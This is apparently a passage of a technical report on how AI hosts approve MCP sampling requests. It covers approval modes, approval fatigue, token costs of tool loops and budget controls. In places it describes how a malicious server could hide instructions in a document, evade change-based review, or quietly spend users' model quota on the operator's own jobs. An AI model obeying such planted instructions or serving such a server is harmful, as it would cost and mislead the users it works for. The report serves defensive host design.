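Hosts already have several ways to reduce approval prompts for tools, but it is less clear which of them apply to sampling. VS Code's manual page *Manage approvals and permissions* and two pages from GitHub describe the modes in the table almost entirely in terms of tools, commands, files and web addresses.

| Mode | What runs without a question | Does it cover sampling? |
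|---|---|---|
| Approval for the session, VS Code | The approved command, website, file or folder | Not listed |
| Approval for the session, Copilot CLI | Later requests of the same type, and any already waiting | Not stated |
| Assisted permissions, VS Code | Tool calls that a model judges acceptable | Not stated |
| Allow all, VS Code | All tool calls | Not stated |
| `--allow-all` or `--yolo`, Copilot CLI | All tools, file paths and web addresses | Not stated |
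| Autopilot, VS Code | All tool calls | No, the user must already have approved the server |

A sampling request isn't a tool call, so on a literal reading none of these modes would approve one. The manual confirms this only for autopilot. For the others, a user could connect a harmless test server, turn the mode on and see whether the host still asks for approval. The question doesn't apply to Claude Code's auto mode, because the official client table lists Claude Code without sampling.

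Hosts that approve sampling once per server show the user only one approval prompt for each server. If an allow-all mode covered that prompt, a newly connected server could use the model without the user ever having agreed.

Grouped approval would be riskier for sampling than for tools. According to GitHub, a Copilot CLI user who approves a permission for the session also approves every waiting request of the same type. Waiting requests to read files in the same project are fairly similar, but ten waiting sampling requests could contain ten different documents, and the user would have read only one of them. A host could safely show several prompts in one window to reduce clicks, but the user would still have to read each prompt.

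Lasting approvals can also record a choice the user never really made. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may just reflect fatigue. For example, a host that offered "always allow" after the user's tenth quick approval of the file summariser could make permanent an approval the user gave only because they were tired.

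VS Code separates permission to run a tool from permission to add its result to the conversation without review, so the user can automate one and keep checking the other. A host that never adds context to sampling requests could separate the two steps of sampling in the same way, asking the user to approve every prompt but to review the response only when it contains a tool call. Forty leases would then need forty approvals instead of eighty.

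### Asking less often

Someone who favours review can accept all this evidence and still argue that the host should ask people to review only the requests that matter. It could do this in at least three ways.

The host could ask the user for approval only when the prompt, the tools or the data change. This would work well for a server that always sends the same prompt about the same data. It would not reduce the number of reviews for the file summariser, because every lease is new. The host could ignore the document and compare only the server's instructions, but then a hidden instruction in a lease would not trigger a review. The host would also have to work out which part is the document, and a malicious server could put its own instructions there. Comparing requests would not catch a tool whose code changes while its name and description stay the same.

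Another option is to ask every time but show only what has changed since the last approved request, with the full text available in one click. In the ten-page tool loop, this cuts the reading from 55 pages to ten. Some evidence suggests it would help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect differences in code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, though this may be because careful people do both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts previews of changes among the most informative things an approval prompt can show, but finds them mainly on file edits, not on the commands that make up most prompts.

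The weakness is that the host treats anything the user has approved as old text. If the user misses a hidden instruction in the first request, the host will stop drawing attention to it in the next nine. The user also still has to read all of each new lease, because it is entirely different from the previous one.

Reviewing only the first and last calls of a loop would reduce twenty approvals to four. The user would see the server's first request and the final result, but could not stop a harmful tool call in round four or a hidden instruction that arrived with a tool's result in round five. The last request contains the whole exchange, so a user who read it carefully could find either one, but only after the tool had run.

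The host also can't reliably tell which request is the last. A server may set `toolChoice` to "none" to force a final answer, but it doesn't have to, and it can send another request after the model has finished. The host can hold back any response without a tool call and show it to the user, who then reviews the final answer but not the request that produced it. Users may also dislike having no reviews in the middle of a task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

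All three designs assume that people will read more carefully if the host asks less often, and Yan's study gives some reason to doubt this. A second group of 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. When an unnecessary action came up, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything.

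Part of that gap arose because the most suspicious participants had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the group with rules also blocked fewer unnecessary actions in total, about 40% against 60%. People who have already set rules may feel that the system is protecting them and treat the remaining prompts as a formality. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Yan recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment.

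## Whether review limits what a server can spend

Even a user who can't judge a prompt can save money by refusing it, because a request that never reaches the model costs nothing. The savings depend on the size of the request and how many more requests would have followed.

### How a request becomes a cost

Model providers usually charge by the token, with one price for input (everything the model reads) and a higher one for output (everything it generates). The input of a sampling request includes the system prompt, all the messages and the definitions of any tools. The total cost also depends on which model the host picks and how many requests the server makes. The user pays for sampling, whereas the server's author would pay if the server used its own provider account.

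In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 10,000-word lease is about 13,300 tokens and costs about 5 cents to read. A 500-token summary adds 1 cent. The extra 1,000 words in Unit 42's demonstration would be about 1,300 tokens and cost just under 3 cents.

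The choice of model can affect cost more than the wording of the prompt. At those list prices, the same number of input and output tokens costs ten times as much with Claude Fable 5.1 as with Claude Haiku 4.5. But models usually differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more overall.

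A sampling request may not cost a subscriber anything extra, but it can use up part of their quota. They may not notice until the host stops answering their own questions before the end of the month.

### What `maxTokens` does and does not limit

`maxTokens` is the only field in a sampling request that directly caps any part of the cost, and the server sets it. Model Context Protocol gives the field's purpose as preventing "runaway completions". The client must not exceed the limit but may generate fewer tokens, so a host can apply a lower cap.

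The limit applies to the output of one request, not the input, and the server can choose a new limit for the next request. The protocol has no field for a total budget, so a user can't tell the server how much it may spend. The result doesn't include a token count either, so even a server designed to keep usage low can't see how many tokens it has used. The host can, because providers normally report the usage for each call.

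`maxTokens` lets the host calculate the most a single request could cost, because the host can count the input tokens before the model runs and the output can't exceed the limit. For the lease, a limit of 500 tokens gives a maximum of about 6 cents. The default of 16,384 tokens in Pydantic's class for server authors would raise that maximum to about 38 cents, even if the summary were just as short.

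### Why a long tool loop costs so much

Tool loops can be much more expensive than single requests because the server resends the whole exchange in each round. Suppose the first request contains 5,000 tokens and each round adds another 5,000. The model then processes 5,000 input tokens in the first call, 10,000 in the second and 50,000 in the tenth.

In general, let *g* be the number of tokens added per call, *r* the number generated per call, and *p* and *q* the prices of one input token and one output token. The input over *n* calls is *g*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), so:

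cost = *p* × *g* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *q* × *r* × *n*

At the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, this comes to 0.01*n*² + 0.03*n* dollars. The output cost grows in proportion to the number of calls, but the input cost grows roughly with its square. Going from 50 calls to 100 therefore almost quadruples the total:

| Calls | Input | Output | Total | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.05 |
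| 10 | $1.10 | $0.20 | $1.30 | $0.50 |
| 50 | $25.50 | $1.00 | $26.50 | $3.48 |
| 100 | $101.00 | $2.00 | $103.00 | $9.45 |

`maxTokens` directly affects only the output column, which is less than 4% of the total at 50 calls. The model's limit of one million tokens would end the loop just before its 200th call, at a cost of about $400, but the server could then start another loop.

These figures are high for ordinary coding work. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses 4,265 real sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which the context grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per call. At 1,800 tokens, the 50 calls would cost about $10 without caching. Most loops are also much shorter than 50 calls. The average was about eight calls per user request, although the longest 1% had at least 86 calls that followed a tool result. A server that reads long documents, however, could easily add more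 than 5,000 tokens per round.

#### What caching saves

With prompt caching, the provider stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges less when the next call repeats it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it again. Caching cuts the cost of the 50-call loop from $26.50 to about $3.50. The squared term remains but is 20 times smaller.

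Repeated input can remain the largest expense even with caching. In *TraceLab*, it made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, compared with 11.2% for output, although providers billed the repeated input at about a tenth of the normal price. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, so a subscriber whose quota counts every token equally would save nothing.

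Whether sampling benefits from caching depends on the host. The proposal that introduced tool-enabled sampling deferred caching instructions to a Model Context Protocol follow-up.

Careful review can cancel the saving. If the user takes more than five minutes over a request, the stored text may expire, and the host has to pay to store the whole history again. If that happened in every round, the 50 calls would cost about $33, which is more than without caching. A host that expects slow reviews could instead pay $8 per million tokens to store text for an hour. The loop would then cost about $4.20, provided the user finished each review within the hour.

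### What a reviewer can tell about the total

In the uncached loop, the first call the user reviews costs 4 cents and the fiftieth costs $1.02, after the user has already spent $25.48 on the first 49. No single request looks especially expensive, so a reasonable person could approve all 50 without deciding that the task was worth $26.50. Refusing the last one saves about a dollar and may leave the task unfinished.

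A host could add the running total to the dialog, but it couldn't reliably show how many calls remain. The server may be unable to predict this either, since the model decides after each result whether to use another tool. *TokenCast* (2026) tries to forecast the remaining usage while an agent works, and notes that this usage depends on both the number of future calls and the length of their inputs.

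Forecasts of token usage made before the work starts are not very good. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token usage, and the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual usage (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. Token usage differed by up to 30 times between repeated runs of the same problem, although the highest figure was typically about twice the lowest.

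People can't easily predict the cost of a task by judging how hard it is. Among problems that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A user who approves the first request because the task looks simple could be badly wrong about the cost.

The reviewer's time also costs money. In Yan's experiment, people spent about eight seconds on each decision. At a wage of $30 an hour, that is nearly 7 cents, more than twice the cost of Unit 42's hidden story. Reading every prompt only to prevent waste of that size would cost more than it saved.

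### Limits that software can apply

A token budget for each server addresses the total directly. The host adds up the usage that the provider reports and stops the server's requests when they reach an amount the user has chosen. The other controls limit one part of the cost each, and most of them are easier to find in existing hosts:

| Control | What it leaves open | Hosts that document it for sampling |
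|---|---|---|
| Output cap per request | Input and number of requests | Hermes Agent |
| Requests per minute | Size of each request and total over a day | Hermes Agent |
| Rounds per tool loop | New loops and very long first requests | Hermes Agent |
| Permitted models | Number of tokens | Hermes Agent, and VS Code's older path |
| Total token or money budget per server | Whether the user wanted the work | Apparently none |
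| Running cost shown to the user | Everything, unless the user acts on it | Apparently none |

Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the company Nous Research, has the most detailed controls. According to its manual, *MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, sampling is on by default for every server. Unless the user changes the settings, each server can make ten requests a minute, with at most 4,096 output tokens per request and five rounds in a tool loop. The user can also set the model for a server's requests, restrict which models the server can request, or turn sampling off. The manual doesn't mention asking the user to approve sampling requests.

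The limit on rounds can reduce spending even when the total number of calls stays the same, because it limits how long the history grows. In the worked example, ten loops of five calls each would cost $4.00, compared with $26.50 for one loop of 50 calls. But a malicious server can still send a long history by putting the same text in a new request.

The default limits also do not set a budget. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, a server that used its full allowance for an hour could generate about $49 of output, and the manual lists no limit on input. Ten requests a minute with close to a million input tokens each would cost about $40 a minute, although the provider's rate limits or the 30-second timeout would probably prevent a server from reaching that rate.

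Hermes Agent has a budget for MCP tools that charge money or credits, for example to create images. A user can list the tools' costs and set a limit for each chat. The approval prompt then shows what the call costs and how much the chat has used. A call that would exceed the limit needs the user's approval even if they previously chose "Always", and the host refuses it if nobody is there to answer. The manual describes this budget only for tools with declared costs, not for sampling. Hermes Agent already counts the tokens each server uses through sampling, so extending the budget to cover them seems feasible.

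VS Code's manual for server authors describes no token budget, call limit or running cost for sampling, on either the older path or the Copilot runtime. The older path's list of permitted models can exclude expensive models, but it doesn't limit how often a server can call the cheapest one.

Developers who build their own host can add a budget in the code that handles sampling requests. For example, the per-server sampling functions in mcp-use could keep a total and refuse requests once it reaches the budget. Developers also have to choose the values for the rate and round limits that the specification recommends.

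#### Asking about the total

With a budget, the host can involve the user without asking about every call. Suppose it asks before each call that would take the total past another multiple of $5. In the uncached 50-call loop, the user would answer five questions, before calls 21, 31, 38, 44 and 49, compared with 100 approvals under full review. They could answer each one by weighing the sum against the value of the task, without having to understand 3,000 lines of code.

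The drawback of a budget is that it can stop useful work after the user has paid for most of it. Some evidence suggests that a generous limit would do little harm. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the models more often repeated views and edits of the same files. These findings don't show that stopping those runs early would have preserved their results, and an economical server could still reach its limit on a long job.

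### Spending that only a reader would question

Review remains useful for a single very large request. A prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $3.60 with Claude Opus 5.5 before the model generates anything. If the dialog shows the estimated cost, a user who asked for a summary of one lease can see good reason to refuse without reading the prompt. A host could catch the same request with a cap on input, but the cap would also block the occasional job that needs that much text.

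A budget also doesn't show whether the work is related to the user's task. If a server added a 1,000-word writing job for its operator to ten of each user's daily requests, each user would lose about 27 cents a day, which could easily fit within a sensible budget. With 1,000 users, the operator would get about $270 worth of text every day. Someone who read one of those prompts in full could notice the extra job and warn other users.

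No one appears to have publicly reported such theft, or any other attack through sampling, outside a demonstration. The small sums would make it hard to notice, particularly for subscribers, who may never see a charge for a single request. A host that shows each server's usage would at least let users check for it.
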